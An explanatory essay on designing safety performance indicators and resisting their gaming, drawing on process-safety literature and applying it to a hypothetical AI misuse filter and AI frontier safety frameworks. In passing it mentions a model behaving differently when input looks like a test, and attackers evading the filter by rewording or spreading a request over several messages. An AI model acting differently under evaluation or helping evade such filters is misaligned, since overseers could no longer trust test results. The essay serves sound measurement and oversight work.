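# Performance indicators for safety work whose results cannot be observed, and how to keep them from being gamed

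## Why safety work is hard to score

A performance indicator is a number that an organisation tracks to judge how well a piece of work is going, such as revenue for a sales team or waiting times for a hospital. Organisations also want such numbers for people who prevent harm, such as the crew that maintains the alarms in a refinery or, more recently, the staff at an artificial intelligence company who try to stop customers from misusing a model. This work is hard to score because its intended result is that something does not happen, and nobody can count the explosions that a maintenance crew prevented.

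A *safety property* is the condition that the work should secure, for instance that no vessel in the plant ruptures. A *safeguard* is a measure that stands between a hazard and harm, such as a valve or an alarm. An *indicator* is an observable quantity that people treat as a sign of a safety property. A *target* is a value or milestone of an indicator that somebody has to reach, with consequences attached. *Gaming* is making an indicator look better in ways that do nothing for the safety property, or that damage it. It can involve dishonesty but often doesn't.

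People can be wrong about what a number is a sign of. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, an essay on refineries and other hazardous plants, Hopkins (2009) notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge air safety by how often airline staff are injured at work. Workplace safety and air safety have little to do with each other.

### A filter and a quarterly number

Suppose a company offers a chat model to the public, and a team of six runs its misuse filter. The filter is a separate, smaller program that reads each request and the model's draft reply, and blocks the reply if it classifies the exchange as serious help with an attack, such as one on a water utility's computers. The safety property is that no attacker gets serious help through the filter. The company handles 10 million conversations a quarter. Last quarter the filter blocked a reply in 4,000 of them, and nobody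 reported serious harm.

The team's manager wants one number every quarter that shows whether the filter is getting better or worse. This is reasonable, because she has to decide whether six people are enough, and every other team sends her a number.

Neither figure answers her question. There were also zero reported cases the quarter before, and a company with no filter and no attackers would have reported the same. The 4,000 blocks are in a way worse, because it isn't clear whether a higher count is good or bad. A rise to 6,000 could mean that there are more attackers, that the filter is catching attacks it used to miss, or that it has started blocking harmless requests such as chemistry homework.

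### Four reasons why nobody can see the property

**The harm is rare.** Hopkins argues that a count of bad events can be treated as a rate only if enough of them occur in the period. If years can pass without one, an annual rate is meaningless, and a single accident does not show that safety has got worse. Whether there are enough events depends on scale, which he calls a "zoom effect". A regulator can chart deaths across an industry, and a very large company may be able to chart its own, but a single site may go many years without a death.

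One site's accident record reveals little about its risk of a major accident. If, for illustration, each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident per year, a regulator with 3,000 sites sees about three a year. A manager who spends 30 years at one site has a 97% chance of seeing none. If her site is ten times as dangerous, she still has a 74% chance of seeing none, so she will probably retire believing that she ran it well.

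**Prevented harm cannot be observed.** Data from more sites or more years would solve the problem of rare events, but it would not show what would have happened without the safeguard. Any of the 4,000 blocked replies might have gone to a novelist, a bored teenager, or an attacker who later found the same material in a textbook. How much harm a block prevented depends on what the person would have done with the reply, which nobody can observe because the person never received it. Medical researchers handle this problem by withholding a treatment from some patients at random and comparing the groups. The company could switch off its filter for a random tenth of its users, but approving that experiment would be a mistake, and the team would still have to wait for harms that are hopefully rare.

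**The fault is hidden inside the system.** An alarm with a dead sensor is as silent as a working alarm when nothing is wrong. Hopkins observes that when an instrument fails a routine test, the failure shows that the plant has already been running in a degraded state, whether or not any harm resulted. The filter may also have a hidden fault, such as being unable to recognise a harmful request that an attacker spreads over five messages. The team reads the conversations that the filter blocked, but conversations like this are among the nearly 10 million it let through, and they don't stand out. This is probably the easiest of the four problems to address, because the fault already exists and someone with the right test can find it.

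**Attackers, and sometimes the tested system itself, adapt to the test.** A valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a person whose request a filter blocks will reword it and try again. A filter that stops 95% of the attacks that the team collected in March may therefore stop far fewer of June's, even though the March score was correct when the team took it. The tested system can adapt too. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, a clean result describes its behaviour under test and perhaps little else. Mathematical work on gamed measures does not always cover such adaptation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens to a goal when somebody optimises a stand-in for it, but it leaves malicious players out of its model and lists them as future work.

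A refinery alarm is hard to score mainly because accidents are rare, no one can observe what would have happened without the alarm, and its faults can stay hidden. A misuse filter has all of these problems and also faces attackers who adapt to it. A remedy for one problem doesn't carry over to the others. For example, pooling records across companies helps with rare harms but not with attackers who change tactics.

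### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish between two concepts. *Safety work* is the set of activities in an organisation whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and training courses. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. They claim that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of the safety of work, because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate.

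They go further and argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that any contribution it makes to preventing injury is only part of its purpose. They do not conclude that it is a waste, because an organisation that did none of it could not convince regulators, customers and others that it was doing enough, and so could not continue to operate. Their model is theoretical, so it does not establish how much of any particular team's work is for show.

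In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety professionals at work and found that they often could not state an objective for their tasks. They concentrated on social work (affirming that safety is valued), demonstrated work (proving safety to outsiders) and administrative work (setting and following rules). Physical work (changing the workplace to make it safer) was organisationally difficult for them. These definitions come from a hostile blog post, *smoke screen safety*. *Smoke screen safety* argues that anyone who accepts the four categories has already accepted Rae and Provan's assumptions about what safety is, and that safety is about helping people to tackle risk. That may be a fair complaint about the categories, but counting the work done still does not measure how much harm it prevented.

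This substitution matters more when nothing will later correct it. Hopkins gives the example of Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners a year were dying when he wrote. If the industry responded with more safety audits at each mine but the death rate did not change, safety would not have improved, though people who knew only the number of audits would be inclined to say it had. The filter team has no equivalent of a death rate, so if it doubled the number of conversations it reviews and the reviews were useless, no later figure would show that.

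### What the number is for

The manager also hasn't said what she will use the number for, and a figure that works well for one purpose can work badly for another. She might want it for *learning*, so the team can find out what to fix; for *reporting*, so she or the board can form a view from outside; or for *rewarding*, so bonuses or headcount depend on it.

If a team runs 200 test attacks against a filter and 30 get through, the miss rate is 15%. The team learns most from the 30 misses, and would learn more from a harder set of attacks that produced 50. A board given the 15% figure would also need to know which attacks got through and how much they matter. If the team is then offered a bonus for a miss rate below 10%, it can improve the filter, which is slow, or it can drop 12 of the attacks that got through, on the possibly true ground that nobody uses them any more. Dropping them lowers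 the miss rate to 9.6% (18 of 188) without changing the filter.

Hopkins makes the general point that once consequences attach to an indicator, people have an incentive to manage the indicator instead of the thing it should indicate. He stresses that they can do this innocently and without lying, as when a manager shortens a training course so that more employees can complete it. He thinks that failure rates, particularly for equipment, are less prone to this than counts of activity, because understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty. That seems right for a pressure valve, but less so for a filter, where the choice of test attacks is a matter of judgement and a team can lower the failure rate in good conscience.

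Some of the best material for learning does not suit the other two uses. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, there was an incident of abnormally low temperature, which Hopkins says the company should have treated as a warning. Events like this can be too unusual and too ill-defined to serve as performance indicators, so an organisation that attends only to its indicators will miss them.

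Indicators should sometimes have consequences. Hopkins holds that they are only worth developing if they drive improvement. At BP's Texas City refinery, recorded leaks and spills rose by 52% in the two years before the 2005 explosion, which he uses as an example of a number that nobody senior had to care about. When a team scores poorly on safety activity, he advises investigating the reasons first. The team may lack the resources to do the work, in which case a penalty will improve the figures but make the work worse.

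### Who said it first

The idea that measures become less reliable under pressure is older than its usual name. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, described how officials come to treat obeying the rules as an end in itself, though the rules began as a means to something else. He called this the displacement of goals, and it can happen without numerical targets or bonuses.

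The name comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to an encyclopaedia cited in McIntyre (2000), this happens with money because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset. When the authorities control one measure of money, business moves to whatever that measure leaves out.

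Campbell, writing about social policy in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which are a tolerable sign of general achievement until raising the scores becomes the purpose of teaching. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, and formulations of his law go back to 1969, so he has a fair claim to have stated it first.

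The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). She adapted it from Hoskin (1996), who restated the law in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's article, *'Improving ratings'*, is about audit in British universities, where auditors examined the institution's provision for students' education more than the education itself. This is close to the substitution that Rae and Provan describe in safety.

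Strathern's wording is the easiest to remember, but it omits Campbell's second clause and Goodhart's "tend to", both of which a safety team needs. Campbell's clause covers damage to the work itself, since a team that reshapes its filter to suit the number may make the filter worse as well as the number misleading. Goodhart's "tend to" matters because the harm is not certain. In the models that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, pushing a measure upwards can keep raising the true goal or can drive it to its minimum, depending on how extreme the gap between measure and goal can get and how that gap varies with the goal.

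## Turning a safety property into indicators

The filter team's manager began with the figures she already had, a count of blocked replies and a count of reported harms, and tried to work out what they meant. It works better to begin with the safety property and look for figures that bear on it. Regulators of chemical plants and engineers of self-driving cars have each published ways of doing this. Their vocabularies differ, but the work comes down to about five steps:

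1. Write the safety property as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. List the safeguards and assumptions that the claim rests on.
3. For each of them, name something people could observe that would count against it.
4. Choose a quantity that counts those observations.
5. Fix the definition of the quantity, the source of the data and the person responsible for it.

Step 1 is harder than it looks. Nobody could show that "the filter is effective" is false, because it leaves open what an ineffective filter would do. "No attacker gets serious help through the filter" could be false, but with 10 million conversations a quarter it almost certainly is, and the manager would learn little from a quarterly report confirming that. A more useful claim is that attackers get serious help through the filter in no more than 10 conversations a quarter. The 10 is invented. In a real company, somebody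 senior would have to choose the number, because choosing it means deciding how much harm to accept. The team also needs a written test for "serious help", such as whether a security engineer who reads the reply thinks it would advance a real attack.

The claim is true only if several other things are also true. The filter has to recognise attacks, and when attackers find a method it misses, the team has to notice and retrain the filter. All the company's traffic has to pass through the filter, including traffic from the phone app that another team launched last month. Most people on the team probably believe all this already, but nobody checks it until someone writes it down.

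Step 3 is to look for evidence against the claim, because evidence for it is too easy to find. Here that means looking for disallowed requests that the filter lets through, since the 4,000 blocked replies can't count against the claim.

### The regulator's method

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, produced *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) with the Chemical Industries Association. The guide is for chemical plants and other sites where an accident could be catastrophic. HSE complained that too many companies measured only failures, so they did not learn that a safeguard was weak until something had gone wrong.

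HSE tells a company to start with what could go wrong, such as a storage tank bursting, and then to identify the immediate causes, such as wear or corrosion. The company next lists the "risk control systems" that guard against each cause, such as the routine of inspecting and maintaining tanks. For each system it writes down a "desired safety outcome", a description of success. If staff find this difficult because the system has been there for years, HSE suggests that they ask what would happen without it. For inspection and maintenance, the desired outcome could be that worn parts never cause safety-critical equipment to break down.

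The company then gives each system two kinds of indicator. A *lagging* indicator shows whether the company achieved the outcome, in this case by counting breakdowns caused by wear. A *leading* indicator shows whether staff are doing the work that should produce that outcome, such as inspecting critical equipment on schedule. HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance" and presents it as the main difference from earlier guidance.

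HSE suggests that companies concentrate on tasks that staff must get right every time, tasks that they do most often, and parts of a system that deteriorate, instead of measuring everything, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. Each leading indicator has a tolerance, which is the point at which senior managers hear about a deviation. The management team should set it, not the person responsible for the activity. Ideally one person collects all the data and raises the alarm.

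HSE also has advice for when the two kinds of indicator conflict. If the leading indicators are good but breakdowns keep happening, the safeguard probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators are poor but there are no breakdowns, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring the wrong activity. For example, it might be counting induction courses when the safety of the process depends on competence at one particular task.

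The second diagnosis needs some care where breakdowns are rare, because poor inspection figures without breakdowns may mean that the inspections are irrelevant or that the plant has been lucky. A manager who assumes the inspections are irrelevant could drop an indicator that was giving her a correct warning.

### Leading, lagging and three types of evidence

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins examined how HSE used the words "leading" and "lagging" and found three incompatible usages. To show this he sorted the indicators in the guide by where the evidence comes from:

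- Type A, or *activity indicators*, measure routine safety work. An example is the proportion of alarm tests that staff complete on schedule.
- Type B, or *test-failure indicators*, measure the failures that this routine work uncovers, such as the proportion of alarms that fail when staff test them.
- Type C, or *in-use failure indicators*, measure failures that come to light through an unexpected event, such as the number of alarms that fail when the plant needs them.

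The label that each type gets depends on which part of HSE's guide the reader follows:

| Type | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (activity) | No label | Leading | Leading |
| B (test failure) | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C (in-use failure) | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

A leading indicator, as formally defined, identifies a hole in a safeguard that staff find during a routine check. This definition covers type B but leaves type A without a label, although many of HSE's own examples of leading indicators are type A. HSE also gives the number of alarms that fail "either in use or during testing" as an example of a lagging indicator, which groups type B with type C. Hopkins sees some logic in this grouping, because both kinds of failure reveal a hole in the plant's defences.

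He found a similar problem in the report of the Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion. The panel warned against relying on lagging indicators, yet one of its most prominent recommendations was for BP to adopt one. All its examples of indicators from active monitoring were type A, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection. That percentage doesn't show how much of the equipment works, because a company can be behind with inspections when all its equipment works perfectly, or on schedule when much of it fails inspection.

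Later guides have not settled how to separate leading from lagging indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, sorts indicators into four tiers in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), with the most serious accidents in Tier 1 and checks on everyday management in Tier 4. It accepts that the line between leading and lagging is indistinct in the lower two tiers and depends partly on how a company classifies its near misses.

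Hopkins concludes that the labels matter little, and he reports that companies he studied choose good indicators without thinking about the labels. He is probably right about the words, but the difference between types A and B matters, and the word "leading" hides it. A company told it needs more leading indicators can add many type A figures and still not know whether any of its alarms work.

### How far to move from the harm

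Hopkins thinks type C is the best indicator of safety where a company can get it, because a safeguard that fails in use brings the plant closer to a major accident. If such failures happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, the priority should be to reduce it. If they don't, the company should move "upstream", towards the earlier events and activities that prevent failures, but only as far as it must to find something it can count.

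Under this rule, Texas City's managers could have judged process safety by leaks, without resorting to counting audits. A single refinery has too few explosions to chart, but Texas City recorded 607 leaks and spills in 2004. A small plant with a leak every few years would have to go further upstream and measure the share of alarms that fail when tested. If it had too few alarms for that, it could track whether the tests happen on time.

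It is best to stop as early as possible because every step away from the harm adds assumptions. Someone who judges a refinery by its leaks assumes that leaks and explosions have common causes. Someone who judges it by completed alarm tests assumes that too, and also that the tests are competent, that somebody repairs the alarms that fail, and that working alarms prevent leaks.

### What counts as a fire

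Step 5, fixing the definition, looks like paperwork, but a count means very little without it. The Baker panel wanted BP to combine fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries in one indicator, so it had to define each of them. Its definition of a fire, which Hopkins reproduces, covered:

- a leak that ignites
- physical traces of burning, such as soot inside a distillation tower
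- burning scaffold boards in a process unit
- a vehicle that catches fire while parked beside an operating unit
- a short circuit in a 120-volt switch
- a ground fault on electrical heat tracing (the wiring that keeps pipes warm)
- a short circuit in electrical power distribution
- a fault in a motor control centre
- faulty electrical switchgear.

The panel also listed fires that should not count, such as one in a rubbish bin in an office building.

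Several of these events count as "fires" even if nobody saw a flame. The panel could reasonably have chosen a different definition, but it had to choose one. Without a shared definition, one refinery would report a shorted switch as a fire while another treated it as routine maintenance, and their figures would differ even though both were honest and equally safe.

CCPS considers an indicator good only if different trained people who measure the same event should get the same result. Its guide has about 30 pages of worked examples to help them do so. The guide also shows how a change of definition can look like a change in safety. In 2021 CCPS took outdoor releases of strong acids and alkalis out of Tier 1, and it stopped counting releases of moderate ones in Tier 2. CCPS notes that this may reduce the number of events companies report but does not reduce the amount released. A chart that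 runs through 2021 could show a false improvement unless the company recalculates the earlier years.

The filter team would face similar questions if it counted harmful answers in live traffic. If one user gets the same answer five times, is that one harmful answer or five? Does an answer count if it contains an error that would stop the attack from working? If the model gave an answer in March and someone found it in July, which quarter does it belong to? How the team settles these questions matters less than settling them before the first count, because afterwards everyone will know which reading gives the better number.

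### Tying an indicator to a claim

In a *safety case*, engineers use evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain first formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for its nuclear industry, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The argument is usually a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence such as test results supporting the narrowest claims.

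UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires manufacturers to check their safety cases against data from the road. Manufacturers do this with *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which such an indicator "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". This means the manufacturer picks a claim, a measurement and a limit, and agrees that the claim is false if the measurement goes past the limit.

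Suppose the claim is that the cars detect pedestrians early enough to slow down gently. The indicator could be the number of emergency stops for pedestrians per 10,000 kilometres, with a limit of one. If the cars make three and the data are right, the claim is false. If they make none, the claim may still be false, because a car might have made no emergency stop for a pedestrian it never detected, who jumped out of the way.

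Ratiu and colleagues stress that a breach shows the claim is false, but the absence of a breach does not show that it is true. They add that a real safety case is so large that engineers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. A manufacturer could therefore stay within every limit and still have an unsafe car, either because an indicator missed a violation or because nobody had attached one to a claim that was false.

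Their proposed remedy is a set of indicators about the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One records every loss that happened when no indicator lower in the tree had passed its limit, and another does the same for breaches of high-level claims. Each such case means the early warnings were insufficient and the engineers need more or better ones. HSE's guide covers a similar situation, in which leading indicators are good and results are bad. HSE blames the safeguard, whereas Ratiu and colleagues blame the indicators. Either could be at fault, so an investigation should consider both. Ratiu and colleagues describe their paper as initial work, so it is too early to say how well the meta-SPIs perform.

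#### An example with numbers

An indicator also needs an *exposure*, the amount of time or number of occasions over which to count. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, treat exposure as one component of an indicator, alongside the measurement and the limit. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself while taxiing, and the accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. If the acceptable risk is one in a million taxi operations, the top-level indicator is at most one such accident in a million operations.

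Collecting a million taxi operations would take a very long time, so Denney and Pai derive further indicators from the safeguards. One safeguard disengages the camera-based system when it goes wrong. In their illustrative figures, this safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To show that it does at least as well in service, they set a limit of no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations under the same conditions (a wet runway at dusk with poor visibility). Because ten is a small sample, a safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would breach this limit by chance in nearly half of such samples.

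They then suppose that staff want to get aircraft off the runway faster, and so let the camera-based system run for longer before disengaging it. Staff now record 4 failures in 10 operations. Adding these to the test results gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. The same data suggest that the runway markings are hidden more often than expected. Together, these two changes raise the estimated chance of an overrun by about half, although it remains in the same official risk category. If staff also delay the emergency brake, the estimated chance rises to about 15 times its original value. The increase in risk can be detected without any aircraft running off the runway.

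Denney and Pai call this *practical drift*. People relax one safeguard after another for sensible operational reasons, nothing bad happens, and everyone takes this as confirmation that the changes were safe. Their indicator detects this drift because staff who relax a safeguard must keep counting failures against the original requirement. If staff had redefined a failure to fit the new practice, some of the 4 failures might have disappeared from the record.

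The same could easily happen to the filter. Suppose users complain about blocked homework and the company loosens the filter for chemistry. The team would be tempted to remove the affected requests from its tests, since the filter no longer has to block them. Under Denney and Pai's rule, the team should keep them and report the rise in misses, so that the company can decide whether the rise is acceptable.

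#### Safety cases for AI models

Several AI developers and research groups have taken up safety cases since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues think that much of this work uses the name without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of the design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI safety cases have mostly addressed whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues also cite an AI safety case that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

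An omission like that makes it much harder to derive indicators, because the safeguards and assumptions appear in the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. If the whole case is that a model failed a set of hacking tests, a team can monitor only whether it still fails them. If the case also includes the assumptions that the tests were hard enough and that users have no better tools than the testers had, the team can recheck both six months later.

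### Key risk and key control indicators

After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They expect a framework to contain two kinds of measurable indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a stand-in for the level of risk, and in practice it usually measures what the model can do. A *key control indicator* is a stand-in for how well the safeguards work.

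The two indicators belong in an if-then rule. If the risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold too. If the company can't achieve that, it should pause development or deployment until it can. For the chat model, the rule could be that once the model completes half of a set of realistic break-in exercises, the filter must block at least 95% of test attacks.

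The control indicator in this rule is a type B indicator. The risk indicator has no real counterpart in Hopkins's scheme, and a refinery needs one less because crude oil doesn't become more explosive from year to year. An AI company may replace its model with a more capable one several times a year. If its filter still misses 15% of attacks, those misses are more dangerous than before, even though the filter's score hasn't changed.

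Published frameworks contain little of this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On numerical thresholds for risk, eight of the companies scored 10% or less, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counts. OpenAI was an exception, and one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

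Thresholds for safeguards against misuse were even rarer. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds, and none set the kind of limit Stelling and colleagues suggest, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% (jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Some companies scored higher for thresholds stated in words. OpenAI scored 75% for describing what its safeguards should achieve, including resistance to jailbreaks and detection of harmful use. Anthropic scored 50% for a standard under which attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. No company scored above 50% for showing that its safeguard thresholds would keep the remaining risk tolerable.

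The overall percentages deserve some caution. They depend on SaferAI's weights and on a benchmark that one of the paper's authors helped propose, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI also helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more in private or less than it promised. Some of the documents have also changed. For example, the assessment used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

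The lack of numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards is harder to explain away, because anyone can check the twelve documents for them. A company might reply that "below 1%" would be falsely precise, since the rate depends entirely on which jailbreaks the testers try. That is a good objection to publishing the number alone, but a weaker one to publishing it with a description of the tests, which is roughly what the Baker panel did for fires.

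### Three indicators for the misuse filter

The filter team can now give its manager something better than a count of blocks. Its claim is that serious help gets through in no more than 10 conversations a quarter. Suppose it has also started to read a random sample of 2,000 conversations a quarter from those that the filter let through, so that it can notice new methods of attack. One indicator of each type might then look like this, with invented results:

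| Indicator | Definition | Data source and owner | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews done on schedule (type A) | Share of sampled conversations that a team member reads within five working days | Review log, kept by the team's coordinator | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) |
| Planted requests blocked (type B) | Share of disallowed requests, inserted on purpose by testers, that the filter blocks | Test log, kept by a tester outside the team | 170 of 200 (85%) |
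| Harmful answers found (type C) | Number of replies in live traffic that meet the written test of serious help | Incident register, kept by the company's security office | 3 |

The review figure would not reveal poor reviewing. Someone who spends ten seconds on each conversation scores as well as someone who reads it properly, and probably better, because they finish on time. The figure also would not reveal whether careful reviewing is useless. If harmful answers are as rare as claimed, 10 in 10 million, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 0.2% chance of containing one. The team could complete every review perfectly for years and never find a harmful answer. HSE would probably call this measuring in the wrong place. The remedy is to draw the sample from conversations that look suspicious.

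The planted requests come closer to measuring the property, because they test whether the filter works. But they would not cover any kind of attack that the testers didn't think of. If all 200 requests fit in a single message, the 85% doesn't measure how well the filter handles attacks spread over five messages. The figure also depends on how hard the requests are, so the team has to keep a fixed set to compare quarters, even while it adds new requests.

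The count of harmful answers is the only one of the three that concerns real users, and Hopkins's ranking would put it first. But his ranking suits safeguards whose failures people tend to notice, such as a leaking pipe or an alarm that stays silent during an emergency. When a filter fails, the user gets an answer, and an attacker has no reason to report it. Finding three harmful answers could mean there were three or 300. If the count rises to nine next quarter, attackers may be doing better or the security office may be searching harder. The register should therefore record how each answer was found and how many hours were spent looking.

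For the filter, then, type B probably deserves the most weight. This follows Hopkins's rule of moving upstream until there is something to count. He had in mind failures that are too rare to give a rate, but the filter's failures may be common and go unseen.

The count of harmful answers is still useful for checking the planted requests. Suppose two of the three harmful answers came from attacks spread over several messages, and the planted set contained no such attacks. The 85% would be accurate for the attacks the testers tried, but it would leave out a method that real attackers were using. Ratiu and colleagues would log this as a failure of the indicators, and the team should add such attacks to the planted set.

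All three indicators could look fine while the phone app bypasses the filter and sends its traffic straight to the model, because the reviewers draw their sample from the filter's records, the testers use the website, and nobody is looking for harmful answers in the app. That risk was on the list of assumptions, and it has an easy indicator. The company could calculate every day the number of conversations that the model handled minus the number that the filter read, which should be zero.

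The manager asked for one number, but an average of 95%, 85% and 3 would be meaningless, and a weighted score would let punctual reviews make up for missed attacks. HSE recommends putting the results on a single sheet, with a traffic light for each indicator if that helps. When managers need to combine several lights into one, HSE suggests that the combined light could be red if any of them is red.

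## What small counts and zero incidents can show

The manager now gets three figures a quarter, and they will move even in quarters when the filter hasn't changed. Before she reacts, she needs to know how much they could move by chance alone, which can be a great deal when events are rare. The arithmetic is fairly simple and is the same for injuries, surgical accidents and harmful answers.

### When the count is zero

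Suppose that after ten quarters the reviewers have read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations that the filter let through, and have found no harmful answers. The true rate could still be above zero. If one in 20,000 such conversations contained a harmful answer, a sample of this size would have a 37% chance of including none.

A more useful figure is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing. Call the rate *p* and the number of conversations *n*. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

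*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommend it for more than 30 cases. It still works reasonably well with fewer. For 20 cases, it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

For the filter, the upper limit is 3/20,000, or 150 per million. The company handled 100 million conversations in those ten quarters, so up to 15,000 could have contained harmful answers. The team claims there were no more than 10 a quarter, or 100 over the same period. The clean reviews are therefore compatible with a rate 150 times the maximum the team claims.

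The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. The 5% means that if the rate were 150 per million, a sample of this size would contain no incidents one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

The rule also gives the sample size needed to support the claim. Ten harmful answers in 10 million conversations is one per million, so the reviewers would need to read roughly 3 million conversations a quarter and find no harmful answers. At a minute per conversation, the six-person team would need about 100 full-time reviewers.

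Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to interpret zero complications more carefully. They took published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. They calculated that the risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another. The second figure is higher because it comes from only about 25 patients, which is too few to show more than very little about a rare injury, so it isn't evidence that the surgeon was more dangerous.

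The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of an event. Random sampling satisfies both assumptions for the conversations in the sampled period. It doesn't ensure that they hold next quarter, when attackers may be using a new method, or if the team retrained the filter halfway through, because the 20,000 conversations then tested two different filters.

### When the count is small

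If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the average number for that period is *m*, the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−*m*) *m*^*k*/*k*!, where e is about 2.718.

A team that expects 4 incidents a quarter and changes nothing will see 2 or fewer in 24% of quarters and 6 or more in 21%. If the company pays a bonus for each quarter with 2 or fewer incidents, half the expected number, this team has a 66% chance of earning at least one bonus a year. A team that halves its incident rate will still miss the bonus in 32% of quarters. If one team in five halves its rate and the others change nothing, 58% of the bonuses will go to teams that changed nothing.

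The problem is worse if the company compares each quarter with the last one. Companies tend to introduce such bonuses after a bad quarter, which is partly bad luck. If the true average is 4 but last quarter's count was 6, the team has a 43% chance of at least halving the count without doing anything.

The same distribution can be used in reverse, to find the long-run averages that are compatible with a count. These are the usual 95% intervals:

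| Events observed | Averages compatible with that count |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The filter team's security office found 3 harmful answers last quarter. If it finds 9 next quarter, the manager should ask for an explanation, but the increase could be due to chance. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, 12 events would split between the two quarters at least as unevenly as 9 and 3 about 15% of the time.

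### The total recordable incident rate

The best-known safety statistic in American industry, the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), has this problem. It is the number of recordable incidents, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours employees worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a TRIR of 1 means roughly one recordable incident per 100 full-time workers per year. An incident is recordable if, for example, the worker needs more than first aid or misses a day of work, and every recordable incident counts equally, whether it is a cut that needs four stitches or a death.

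Companies use TRIR to choose contractors and assess managers, often to one or two decimal places. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argue that this is nearly always a mistake. They illustrate it with three invented companies:

| Company | Incidents | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to about 1,130 |
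| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company A simply had an accident in its first week or so of business. Companies B and C both have a fair amount of data, and B looks nearly twice as dangerous as C. Their ranges overlap, but that doesn't show whether the rates differ significantly, because two rates can do so even when their intervals overlap. Hallowell and colleagues call the two records statistically indistinguishable because C's range lies entirely within B's, but C's range starts at 0.54 and B's starts at 0.69.

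A direct comparison still supports their conclusion. The two companies had 31 incidents between them, and B accounted for 14% of the hours. If they were equally safe, B would have 7 or more of the 31 incidents about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. This doesn't show that they are equally safe, because B's true rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds of C's to more than four times C's.

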